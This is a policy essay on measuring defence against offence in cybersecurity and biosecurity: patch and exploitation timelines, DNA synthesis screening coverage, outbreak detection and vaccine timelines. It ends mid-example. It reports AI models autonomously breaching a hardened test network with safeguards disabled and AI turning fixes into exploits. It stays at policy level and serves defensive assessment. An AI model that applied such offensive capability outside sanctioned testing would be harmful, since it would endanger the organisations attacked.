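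The security company Detectify studied 1,293 firms and found that between 86 and 97 per cent of their open high and critical flaws were over 90 days old, as Zorz (2026) reports in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*. This figure is more alarming than the median, but it is a weaker signpost because flaws that are fixed slowly accumulate among those open at any moment. Suppose a firm gets ten new flaws a week, fixes nine within a week and leaves the tenth for a year. At any moment it has about nine flaws that it will soon fix and 52 that it is leaving for a year. Nearly two-thirds of its open flaws are over 90 days old, although it fixes 90 per cent of new flaws within a week.

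The steps multiply. If maintainers have released fixes for 12 per cent of reported flaws, and half of the affected machines have installed each fix, then

protected share = 0.12 × 0.5 = 6%

The figure of one half is an assumption, but the calculation illustrates why improving one step may do little. Finding twice as many flaws would leave the share at 6 per cent at best, while getting every machine to install the existing fixes would double it.

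Releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that AI can turn a published fix into a working attack before users have received the update.

The usual convention of keeping a flaw secret for 90 days while the maintainer works on it also carries risk, because it is safe only if nobody else finds the flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that independent rediscovery is becoming more common. From January 2027, the company will therefore publish high and critical flaws after 30 days and others after 45, with exceptions for software that is hard to update. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to about 1,650 in November, which is consistent with frequent rediscovery, though some duplicates may be Anthropic's own. If maintainers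 cannot meet the new deadlines, more unfixed flaws will become public, so the share of flaws fixed within 30 days will be worth recording from January.

### Measuring attack and defence across the whole internet

Glasswing's figures describe one company's findings, not whether defenders in general are gaining. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that he had only ever been able to judge that by impression. In *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance*, Schneier (2025) welcomed a framework by Jason Healey and Tarang Jain of Columbia University as the first set of measures for everyone's security together.

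Healey (2024), in *Measuring Policy Effectiveness of Cyber Defensibility and Deterrence*, argues that cyber policy needs the kind of curves central bankers use. A central banker needs to know whether inflation is rising quickly, but can act without knowing whether it is 7.6 or 7.8 per cent. He says officials should choose indicators, plot the existing trend, write down how they expect a policy to change it, and then track the result. His main example is the American military's policy of disrupting hackers on foreign networks. Its supporters promised strong effects but never said whether attacks should drop sharply or merely grow more slowly, so it is hard to tell if the policy worked.

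Glasswing has the same problem. In May, Anthropic expected many more fixes to arrive soon but gave no number. The number of released fixes has since risen more than sixfold, which both the company and its critics can cite as support for their view.

Healey and Jain (2025), in *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, define winning as shifting advantages from attackers to defenders and keeping them there. They sort indicators into three groups. Threat indicators show whether attackers have to work harder, vulnerability indicators show whether software is getting safer, and consequence indicators show whether incidents do less harm. For each group, they ask what they would expect to see if defenders were gaining, then look for data that companies have collected for years.

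Healey and Jain's readings, which go up to 2025, were better than they expected on threat and vulnerability. The time organisations take to detect intruders has fallen from more than 400 days to about a dozen. The share of applications without any of ten well-known types of flaw rose from 32 per cent in 2020 to 52 per cent in 2025. But consequences did not improve. Reported incidents per quarter grew 650 per cent over 15 years, and the median loss per incident grew 15-fold. Healey and Jain suggest that pressure on attackers may have removed the weak ones and left "fewer but fiercer predators". Since 2008, the largest companies had become a third less likely to suffer an incident, while small businesses had become twice as likely. This gap matters because a distributed path depends on ordinary hospitals and town councils as well as on well-defended banks.

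Four of their indicators suit an outside observer:

| Indicator | Group | Where to find it | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median days to install a fix | Vulnerability | Bitsight, published by Moody's; internet scans | Misses machines on private networks |
| Number of flaws that attackers use, and how soon | Threat | VulnCheck; Google; the list kept by CISA, the US cyber agency | More searching finds more cases |
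| Median days to detect an intruder | Threat | Yearly reports by Mandiant and Verizon | Falls if attackers simply work faster |
| Incidents and losses | Consequence | Regulators, insurers, ransomware payments | Depends on victims reporting |

Time to exploitation and detection time can mislead when AI speeds up attacks. The average time before attackers used a newly disclosed flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to five in 2023. Healey and Jain count that as a hopeful sign, because attackers may have to hurry when companies install fixes quickly. But the time would also fall if attackers had just become better at writing attacks. Likewise, detection time is short when an intruder finishes in an afternoon, whatever the defenders did. Each indicator is more informative when paired with another that would change differently if attackers had simply become faster.

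### Readings from late 2026

Security researchers give each publicly known flaw a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. VulnCheck counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searches, though only about 0.5 per cent of the year's CVEs trace back to Anthropic. Anyone can follow the total on Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, which breaks it down by severity and by the organisation that reported each flaw.

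The total number of flaws found is a poor indicator on its own, because it rises when defenders search harder and would also rise if software were getting worse. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security. These fixes improve Microsoft's code but give every customer more updates to test and install. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, advises security teams to choose which flaws to fix based on whether attackers are using them and can reach them, since severity scores alone no longer narrow the list enough.

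One number seems reassuring. VulnCheck finds that attackers use about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, and that this share has barely moved. But the share applies to a total that has doubled:

2025: 1.4% × 48,150 ≈ 670 flaws in use by attackers

2026 to mid-November: 1.4% × 100,222 ≈ 1,400

If the total number of flaws doubles and the share that attackers exploit stays the same, defenders have twice as many exploited flaws to deal with. A hospital's staff have more work if urgent updates have gone from 670 to 1,400, even if nobody attacks tens of thousands of other flaws. The increase for any one hospital depends on how many of the exploited flaws are in software it runs.

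Google's researchers count more narrowly and get a smaller rise. They found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). At that pace the year would end with about 210, an increase of two-thirds, while monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 to 10,740. The share of flaws exploited may therefore have fallen even though the number rose. The 2026 figures will grow as attackers exploit flaws disclosed late in the year.

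Sources disagree on how much time defenders have after disclosure. The security company Rapid7 found that 71 per cent of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, examined 1,656 flaws on CISA's list and found a median of 272 days between publication and listing, with only 23 per cent listed within a week. The two figures probably measure different things. CISA opened its list in late 2021 and added many flaws that attackers had already used for years, which lengthens the median. Rapid7's figure covers a single recent quarter, so it is the better guide to current speed. Heaton's figure reflects the continued use of old flaws, which remain useful to attackers until they are fixed.

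Reports of actual attacks have also risen. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. It thought that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, which is about an eightfold rise in the daily rate, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*.

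Neither reading is clear evidence of a trend. The British one has no published number, and a single campaign could cause much of a two-week jump in the Japanese one, because a breach at one supplier can make many of its customers file reports at once. Both would be more informative if they persisted into 2027.

### Whether AI favours defenders

The first point in defenders' favour is early access. Glasswing's partners had Mythos Preview about four months before a comparable open-weight model appeared, and they found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, and in October merged Glasswing and its programme for verified security professionals into one programme with three levels of access.

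AI also makes it easier to remove whole classes of flaw. About 70 per cent of the flaws Microsoft fixes come from errors in handling memory, which languages such as Rust largely prevent. Rewriting old programs in Rust used to cost too much, but Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved a program of about 535,000 lines to Rust in 11 days. Deleting or switching off code that attackers can reach and users don't need takes less work, and removing a feature also removes its undiscovered flaws. Constantin's *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (2026) describes Claude proposing such changes in 25 open-source projects, and quotes the researcher Halvar Flake calling this "the one thing that reliably works".

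Automatic repair could shorten the remaining steps. If a model can write a fix along with the report, the maintainer only has to check it, and if the software updates itself, the user has nothing to do. KIberblick runs its own small AI search for flaws, checks each one and attaches proof before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 findings, compared with 12 per cent for Glasswing, though a small sender can pick responsive projects.

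Some evidence also suggests that attackers have made little use of the vulnerabilities AI finds. By November, attackers had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, compared with about six expected at the general rate of 1.4 per cent. In July a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was helping research more than exploitation, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). This supports the defenders' case only weakly, because Anthropic reports its findings privately, so attackers hear of them late, and criminals who use AI to find a flaw themselves do not announce how they found it.

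The argument that AI favors attackers rests on the gap between finding a flaw and installing the fix. An attacker needs only one working attack, while a hospital has to test a fix against its other software before installing it. Moody's expects AI to make attacks cheap enough that small and medium-sized companies become worth attacking, and those companies have the fewest staff to install updates. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the frontier in hacking. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is already changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. It suggests that attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on published fixes than to look for unknown flaws. Those attacks would come between a fix's release and its installation, when defenders are slowest.

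Tests of attack ability add to the concern. On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network unaided in every run they completed. The designers had hardened the network and planted no deliberate way in, and the models did original security research to get through. A typical attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The test conditions favoured the models, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended.

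The result is strong evidence that models can now attack well-built networks. It is much weaker evidence about how often such attacks would succeed against defenders who are watching, and it is no evidence about who will have the models. If hospitals could run the same test on their own networks for $168 and repair the weaknesses it revealed, the models' attack skills would help them too. The simulation would be a more useful test of the balance between attackers and defenders if it included live defenders with equally good AI.

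Most of the measurements so far would look much the same whether defenders or attackers were gaining, because the numbers of discoveries and fixes rise in both cases. The share of affected machines still unfixed on the day attackers first use a flaw would best separate the two cases. It falls if defenders speed up more than attackers, and rises if attackers speed up more.

A rough version is possible with older data. Suppose machines get their fixes at a constant rate, so that half remain after the median time m, half of those after another m, and so on. The share still exposed after t days is then

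exposed share = 0.5^(t/m)

Healey and Jain cite a median of 112 days for resolving serious flaws in 2017 and 37 days in 2024, from Cobalt, a company that tests its customers' security. They also give the fall in attackers' time from 63 days to five. Combining these figures gives:

| Case | Median days to fix (m) | Days to first attack (t) | Share still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2018 | 112 | 63 | 68% |
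| About 2023 | 37 | 5 | 91% |
| Fixes at the 14-day example threshold | 14 | 5 | 78% |
| Nearly automatic updates | 2 | 5 | 18% |

Both sides became faster, but attackers improved more, so defenders were worse off. The exact shares are not very reliable, because the calculation mixes data on different organisations and real installation tends to be quick at first and then very slow. The calculation still suggests that a 14-day median, though much shorter than today's 87 days, would be too slow against attackers who need five. Only automatic updates installed within a day or two reduce the exposed share to a level a country could tolerate.

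An outsider could track the real figure each quarter. VulnCheck and CISA publish the dates they learn of attacks, and internet scans show which versions of a program are running. For each flaw that came under attack in the quarter, the observer would record the share of visible machines without the fix on the published date, counting it as 100 per cent if no fix existed, and then take the median across flaws. It would be reasonable to read two quarters of decline in the median as evidence for the defenders' case and two quarters of increase as evidence for the attackers', with at least 20 flaws in each quarter so that one unusual program cannot determine the result.

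The figure would miss attackers who log in with stolen passwords, since software fixes don't stop them. It also depends on someone noticing the first attack, and if the recorded date is too late, defenders look better than they were. Counting breaches as well would partly make up for both problems. If the exposed share fell for a year while breach reports kept climbing, attackers would probably have moved to stolen passwords or to flaws that defenders had not yet discovered.

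## Measuring defensive deployment in biosecurity

In cybersecurity, breaches happen every week, so an observer can count failures, but biosecurity has almost no such record. According to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide from an American think tank, there is no known case of anyone building a bioweapon from synthetic DNA. A year without an attack would look the same whether defences were good or absent, so an observer has to measure readiness instead.

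Biology also favours attackers. *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* (Moulange, 2025) summarises a RAND analysis that found four advantages for attackers. A pathogen copies itself and spreads while people are still making the vaccine. A vial of pathogen costs far less than billions of vaccine doses. Attackers can choose one of more than 1,500 pathogens known to infect people, while defenders have to prepare for all of them. And attackers can keep trying, while defenders have to succeed every time to prevent a pandemic. Defenders' one advantage is that they have more money and can mostly work in the open.

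A defence holds if it can be deployed in less time than the preparation window plus the time an attack takes to prepare. Software fixes cost almost nothing to copy, but vaccines need factories, regulators and people willing to take them. IFP notes that the Covid-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries still waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Open-weight models trail the frontier by months, so no plausible lag is long enough for a two-year defence that starts when the threat appears. Defenders can make attacks slower to prepare, as DNA screening does, or shorten their own response with earlier detection and faster vaccines. They can also put protection in place before an outbreak, such as respirators and clean indoor air.

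### How much synthetic DNA gets screened

Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial providers. Providers that screen orders check each sequence against a list of dangerous ones and check that the customer is a legitimate user. IFP's team compared more than 200 other points where defenders could intervene and found none as promising as screening DNA orders, because nearly every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen needs synthetic DNA.

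People usually quote an old figure, that about 80 per cent of the gene synthesis market screens its orders. In 2009 five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), agreed on a common screening protocol, and said that together they had about 80 per cent of world capacity, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* (2009). *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the American engineering biology consortium EBRC, gives the same share for the IGSC's members but treats the true share of screened orders as unknown. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the policy group ARI, cites experts who estimate that 20 per cent of orders go unscreened. The industry has changed enormously, so the share is unlikely to have stayed the same for 17 years, and people are more probably repeating the first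 estimate.

Counting companies gives a much lower figure. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson et al., 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known providers, under 10 per cent, have screening that an outsider can identify. The real share is higher, since a provider can screen without advertising it. The share also depends on which products are counted. IFP estimates that roughly 200 companies make gene-length DNA, and even if all 69 were among them, the share would be about a third. IFP's target for 2030 is for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers, so comparing the market-share figure with that target would wrongly suggest that the industry has almost reached it.

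Test orders show whether screening works. In one test, researchers used the name of a fictitious organisation with no laboratory to order material that should have raised questions. Zakaria and colleagues report that 36 of 38 providers shipped it, including 12 of the 13 consortium members. The refusal rate was therefore about 5 per cent, against the example threshold of 95 per cent for an opening path. IFP's guide says that critics hotly debated the method of a 2025 study in this field, but that unpublished studies done with industry and government support the general finding that screening is inadequate. Staff of Sentinel Bio wrote the guide. Their employer funds work on screening and so has an interest in the problem, but they also helped with one of the unpublished studies and have seen evidence from two others.

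Publishing test results carries a risk that publishing software statistics mostly doesn't. A criminal could use a list of the providers that failed to choose where to buy, and a list of those that passed would help almost as much. Testers should publish the overall pass rate and give the names to a regulator. Outsiders then have to trust the tester, so it matters that the tester has no financial tie to the industry.

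### Whether the law requires it

In 2024, *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* found that no country legally required screening. Since then, governments have mostly produced draft measures. The table draws on *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) and on *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

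| Jurisdiction | Status in late 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued on 5 November 2026; full force in October 2027 | Anyone who takes federal life-science funding |
| European Union | Proposed law; adoption expected in 2027 | Every business that sells or makes synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled over its provisions on genetic modification | Would cover private companies |
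| United Kingdom | Guidance published in October 2024 | Nobody; compliance is voluntary |

Counts of "adopters" can mislead because they may include jurisdictions that have only proposed rules, as Zakaria and colleagues' count does with the EU and New Zealand. An observer should count only rules in force and record whom each one binds. No rule in force in any of the four jurisdictions yet requires every provider to screen. Britain may move next, since Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) reported in August that the British government planned tighter rules on AI in gene-making technology.

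The American policy is still an advance because it replaces companies' own assurances with checks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify screening tools and test suppliers, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. NTI points out that the policy doesn't bind privately funded buyers, that a later administration can revise it, and that NIST's duties depend on funding. Two bipartisan bills in Congress would help extend the rules to privately funded buyers.

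By IFP's count, laws covering every gene-length provider in the United States, China and the EU would reach 69 per cent of the world's providers. The United States has 25 per cent, China 33 per cent and the EU 11 per cent, so without China the laws would reach only 36 per cent. American rules also apply to foreign companies that want American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the United States makes 30 to 40 per cent of world purchases, and they think its rules could plausibly reduce risk from about half of global orders. It would be reasonable to judge the path to be opening if binding rules covering 60 per cent of providers are in force by the end of 2028.

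### What 80 per cent coverage is worth

If companies with 80 per cent of a market screen orders, a buyer who knows which companies don't can order from one of them. Coverage of 80 per cent stops that buyer no better than coverage of 10 per cent. Partial coverage protects people only if criminals can't tell which companies screen, and if a blocked order has consequences.

IFP's model of a screening system follows a bad actor through repeated attempts. A simpler version shows the main effect. Let c be the share of providers that screen and e the chance that screening catches a dangerous order. The chance that one attempt at a randomly chosen provider succeeds is

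s = 1 − c × e

Let r be the chance that a blocked attempt ends the matter, because the police step in or the person gives up. The chance of eventual success is then

P = s / (1 − (1 − s) × (1 − r))

With c at 80 per cent, e at 90 per cent and r at one half, s is 28 per cent and P is 44 per cent. Other levels of coverage give:

| Providers that screen | Success if the buyer can't tell who screens | Success if the buyer can tell |
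|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 100% |
| 50% | 71% | 100% |
| 80% | 44% | 100% |
| 95% | 25% | 100% |

If nobody reported or followed up blocked orders (r = 0), every figure in the middle column would also be 100 per cent. Reporting matters as much as refusing, so an observer should record how many blocked orders providers pass to the authorities.

The share in the formula must be the share of companies that screen. Suppose that 20 large companies out of 100 take 80 per cent of orders, and only those 20 screen. Although they screen 80 per cent of orders, a buyer who picks a company at random has a 20 per cent chance of choosing one that screens, so the 20 per cent row applies.

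In IFP's fuller model, which also counts people deterred by fear of being caught, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, and results improve quickly once coverage passes 50 to 60 per cent. IFP compares the effect to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars those were. The comparison makes screening look slightly more effective than it is, because a car thief wants many cars and risks arrest with each, while somebody planning a biological attack might need to succeed only once.

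Screening may also lose value over time. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio warn that technical advances and AI agents may leave many current screening methods inadequate unless developers update them, and say they would give screening lower priority if it stopped being robust. The Senate version of the American bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, also describes screening as a stopgap. Testers therefore need to revise their test orders every year and report which version they used, or a stable pass rate could hide a growing weakness.

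### Detecting an outbreak

Sequencing machines can read the genetic material in sewage, or in swabs from arriving travellers, and find a pathogen before doctors recognise a new disease. The American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes readings from its wastewater network every week. The number of sites is easy to count but is a poor measure on its own, because a site that tests only for Covid and influenza would miss an unfamiliar virus, and a laboratory that takes three weeks to return a result may be too late. A better measure is the number of sites that sequence everything in a sample, together with how often they sample and how many people they cover. The Hoover Institution calls for this kind of "threat-agnostic" detection.

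The delay to detection is worth more attention than the number of sites, because an outbreak grows exponentially. If cases double every T days, a delay of d days multiplies them by

2^(d/T)

If cases double every four days, they grow 38-fold during a 21-day delay and 3.4-fold during a seven-day delay. Cutting the delay from three weeks to one would leave responders with about an eleventh as many cases to trace.

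The 7-1-7 target gives health ministries a common standard of seven days to detect a suspected outbreak, one day to report it and seven to mount a first response. Ministries can measure themselves against it after every natural outbreak, so it provides data without waiting for an attack. However, it leaves out outbreaks that nobody noticed, and it depends on a start date that has to be worked out afterwards and is often a guess. To fill part of this gap, an outside tester could run a drill by sending laboratories unlabelled samples containing a harmless microbe and recording how many days they take to report something unusual.

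Governments' own plans are another source of evidence. The Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) covers a year's progress, sets targets for the next 12 months and includes a new approach to biosurveillance. The share of targets Britain meets by July 2027 will be easy to measure, but a high share could reflect modest targets. Some gaps don't appear in such plans. Atanda (2026), in *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, observes that American border agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard protocols for identifying it.

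### From a sequence to a vaccine

After Covid, governments and the vaccine funder CEPI adopted the goal of having a vaccine ready for authorisation within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The benchmark is the 326 days between 11 January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the Covid virus's sequence, and 2 December, when Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine. An international secretariat set up to support the goal reports on progress each year.

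The 326 days are a best case in some ways. Researchers had already studied related coronaviruses for years, and governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines would work. A vaccine against an unfamiliar family of viruses could take much longer. The 326 days also end at authorisation, which doesn't protect anyone until doses are given. An observer should therefore also measure the time until, say, 70 per cent of health workers in low-income countries have had a dose. For Covid this took several times longer than authorisation, and developing a vaccine in 100 days would barely shorten it if the delay lies in manufacturing and delivery.

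Neither clock runs between pandemics, so an observer needs substitutes. Two are public budgets and the number of virus families for which a prototype vaccine has finished early human trials. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, an essay on the future of biosecurity, notes that the 2026 budget proposal included a $361 million cut to BARDA, the American agency that pays for much late-stage development of vaccines and drugs for emergencies. The proposed cut points towards the path closing, but Congress often changes such figures, so the money BARDA actually spends is a more reliable measure.

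### Respirators and clean air

A good respirator protects its wearer against any airborne pathogen, including one nobody has seen before. The useful measure of a stockpile is how many days it would last. Suppose that a country has 20 million workers who must keep food, power and hospitals running, and each uses one disposable respirator a day. A stock of 500 million would last

500 million ÷ 20 million = 25 days

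Covering the 326 days before a vaccine would take about 6.5 billion disposable respirators, or 20 million reusable ones with some spare filters, since the filters last for months. A count of units would rank the 500 million disposables far above the 20 million reusables, even though only the reusables would last until the vaccine.

The figure for mask stocks has to come from national stockpile agencies, and it should give the type, age and location of the masks, because masks expire, do not fit every face, and are useless if they cannot be delivered in time. Where a government keeps its inventory confidential, purchase contracts and state auditors' reports are the best substitutes. Contracts also show whether factories have promised to increase production in an emergency, which a stock figure leaves out.

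Cleaning indoor air protects people without requiring them to do anything. Ventilation, filters and far-ultraviolet light (short wavelengths that disable airborne microbes but hardly penetrate skin) all reduce the amount of infectious material in the air. Engineers can compare them by how many full changes of clean air per hour each provides the equivalent of. If a classroom has two changes an hour and new filters add six, the level of virus in the air settles at a quarter of what it was. The natural measure of deployment is the share of schools, hospitals and care homes that reach a set number of changes.

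Producing that figure would require taking instrument readings in a sample of buildings. Sales of filters and lamps are a poor substitute because they don't show whether anybody has switched the devices on. Building rules are a better substitute. In 2023 ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and ventilation engineers, issued a standard for how much clean air each occupant needs when infection risk is high, and an observer can count the cities and countries that make it compulsory.

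Research funding is an even earlier sign, and it is poor in the United States. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, a policy proposal, finds that the federal portfolio for advanced research and development has no dedicated programme for air filtration, far-ultraviolet light and better respirators. It argues that these could be much more cost-effective than drugs because they prevent exposure. A named programme with its own budget would be a modest first threshold.

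### What Moulange would ask of a government

Moulange complains that many people endorse defensive acceleration but nobody has spelled out what it requires. His own version, written mainly for the British government, has three steps:

1. Choose a strategic area that matters, and find the technologies within it that probably favour defence.
2. Develop those technologies first, faster or further than ones that help attackers or help both sides equally.
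3. Plan in advance how to get the results to the people who defend the country, and carry out the plan.

The second step is especially hard in biology because a neutral tool is not enough. AI that designs proteins can improve vaccines and pathogens about equally, so the attackers' four advantages determine who gains more. Moulange prefers forensic tools that show whether somebody engineered a sequence and trace it to a laboratory. These tools don't help attackers, and they make punishment more likely, though the threat of it would not deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Moulange also borrows a test from Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, who would ask developers how long a rival state, or a terrorist group with the resources of early Al Qaeda, would need to turn a new technology into a weapon.

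Moulange thinks people neglect the third step most. Researchers announce that a tool will speed up vaccine development without asking whether vaccine developers want it. He wants funders to check that the intended users need a tool, give those users priority access to early versions, and run randomised trials with expert defenders to measure how much it helps them.

A trial of whether AI speeds up defensive work is feasible, because researchers have already run one on whether it helps novices make a virus. IFP describes an eight-week laboratory study of 153 biology novices, some of whom had access to language models from mid-2025. The models did not substantially help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, though the group with access did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. A defensive trial could give the newest models to half of a group of vaccine or forensics teams and compare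 how long each half takes to finish a realistic job. The number of completed trials of this kind, and the time saved in each, would measure defensive deployment more directly than budgets do.

Access is also easy to measure. In October 2025 Moulange wrote that many of his colleagues in pandemic preparedness had yet to benefit from any special access programme at a major AI company. Each year, an observer could ask national biodefence laboratories how many days after a frontier model's release their scientists could use it for their real work without the biological refusals that ordinary users face. The path is closing if that delay is longer than the time it takes for a comparable open-weight model to appear, since attackers could then have such a model first.

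Britain's Cabinet Office has since announced up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments for using AI against biological threats (*Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026). That satisfies the first step and perhaps part of the second. Moulange's third step would require knowing which defenders use a tool from the laboratory daily a year from now, which the announcement cannot show.

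In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Moulange ranked the options by how robust they are in the long run, with controls on access lowest, safeguards in AI models in the middle and defensive acceleration highest. Controls such as DNA screening could be in place within a year or two, but most of the defences he favours could not.

### Who supplies shared defences

Nearly all of these defences are public goods, meaning that people benefit whether or not they pay. A DNA provider that screens bears the cost, while most of the safety benefit goes to others. IFP cites a study which found that checking a customer costs $1.18 with AI help, against $14.04 for a human reviewer. Even $1.18 puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors skip the check. British analysis estimates that mandatory screening brings society £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, but the company paying for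 the screening does not receive that return.

Many people in the field conclude that governments have to supply these defences or compel others to. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a DNA provider argues that voluntary cooperation cannot secure the industry when one company's failure undermines the rest. In GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, AI developers and life scientists who disagree about much else in AI policy ask legislators to make screening compulsory. The start-ups Valthos and Red Queen Bio raised $30 million and $15 million for biodefence, but *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* finds it hard to see who their customers would be apart from government agencies. The Hoover Institution, by contrast, wants private "bioaudits" to certify laboratories, companies and universities.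 Private auditors could do this checking, as they do for company accounts, but companies submit to financial audits largely because the law and investors make them.

The distributed path is less distributed if governments have to supply the defences, but it can still work if many governments each supply their own. It fails if everyone relies on one government, and screening is close to that. Thousands of laboratories and hundreds of companies would carry it out, but American purchasing power gives companies elsewhere much of their reason to join, and the American policy depends on an executive decision and NIST's budget. Mehta and Hopkins see the policy's reach as a strength because it spreads screening without a treaty, but it also means that one policy change in Washington could undo much of the world's coverage.

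Vaccines are similarly exposed, because few countries can develop and make them. Surveillance is less exposed, since any country with a sequencing laboratory can run its own, although each depends on others to report what they find. Air-cleaning equipment and respirators are the most distributed, because a school, a company or a family can buy them without anybody's permission. They come closest to Buterin's idea of d/acc, so the lack of a federal research programme for them is a worse sign for a distributed path than the amount of money involved would suggest.

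An observer can test whether a defence depends on one supplier by recording the share of its funding or rules that comes from the largest supplier, and judging whether it would still work a year after that supplier withdrew. If screening, surveillance and vaccines would all stop working, the world relies on one protector, even if every measure of deployment is rising.

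## Reading the signposts together and changing strategy

Someone reviewing the signposts in December 2026 would find leading developers about two months apart, software fixes that take months to install, and DNA providers that ship suspicious orders. A reviewer who had not decided beforehand how to combine these readings could easily emphasise the ones that suit a favourite strategy.

In Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman of Yale Law School ask whether AI will reach superintelligence, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. The possible answers combine into eight worlds. Sullivan and Feldman want the US government to keep a plan ready for each, while intelligence agencies track signals such as replication speed and update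 the odds of each world. Their goal is American advantage, but the method works for other goals too.

### The periodic review

A review has five steps:

1. Collect each reading from a source named in advance, and note when the data end as well as when somebody published them.
2. Compare the reading with its threshold.
3. Update the probability that the path is viable.
4. Decide whether to change what one is doing.
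5. Record the readings, the reasoning, any disagreement, and what would reverse the decision.

A review every three months suits most of the signposts. A sudden jump in a dangerous capability should trigger an extra one.

Naming the source in advance matters because two honest sources can give very different figures. Anthropic's ledger put the share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed at 4 per cent, while its dashboard put it at 12 per cent. A reviewer with no rule about sources could have used either number.

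Compared with the example thresholds, the latest readings look like this:

| Signpost | Latest reading | Data from | Example threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest rival's lag | About 2 months | April 2026 | Closing above 18 months | Not crossed |
| Open-weight lag in hacking | 4 to 7 months | July to October 2026 | Closing if below defence time minus attack time | Depends on defence time |
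| Replication of ten useful capabilities | None | – | Closing if fewer than half matched in 12 months | Nobody has drawn up the list |
| Largest owner's share of compute | About a quarter | December 2025 | Closing above a third | Not crossed |
| Followers with a safety framework | Under half after 33 months | June 2026 | Opening if half within 18 months | Not met |
| Median days to install a fix | 87 | February 2026 | Opening if under 14 | Not met |
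| DNA providers refusing a suspicious order | About 5% | Published 2026 | Opening if 95% | Not met |

A signpost that crosses its threshold for a closing path is stronger evidence of closing than one that only fails to reach its threshold for an opening path. Three signposts have not reached their opening thresholds, and only the open-weight lag might have crossed its closing threshold.

### Updating by likelihood ratios

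A likelihood ratio is the probability of a reading if the path is viable, divided by its probability if the path is not. If the starting probability that the path is viable is p, the starting odds are p/(1 − p). Multiplying these odds by the ratio for each reading gives the updated odds, and the updated probability is odds/(1 + odds).

Suppose the reviewer starts at 30 per cent, which is odds of 0.43, and has three readings. The ratios below are illustrative, since no data set exists from which anyone could calculate them:

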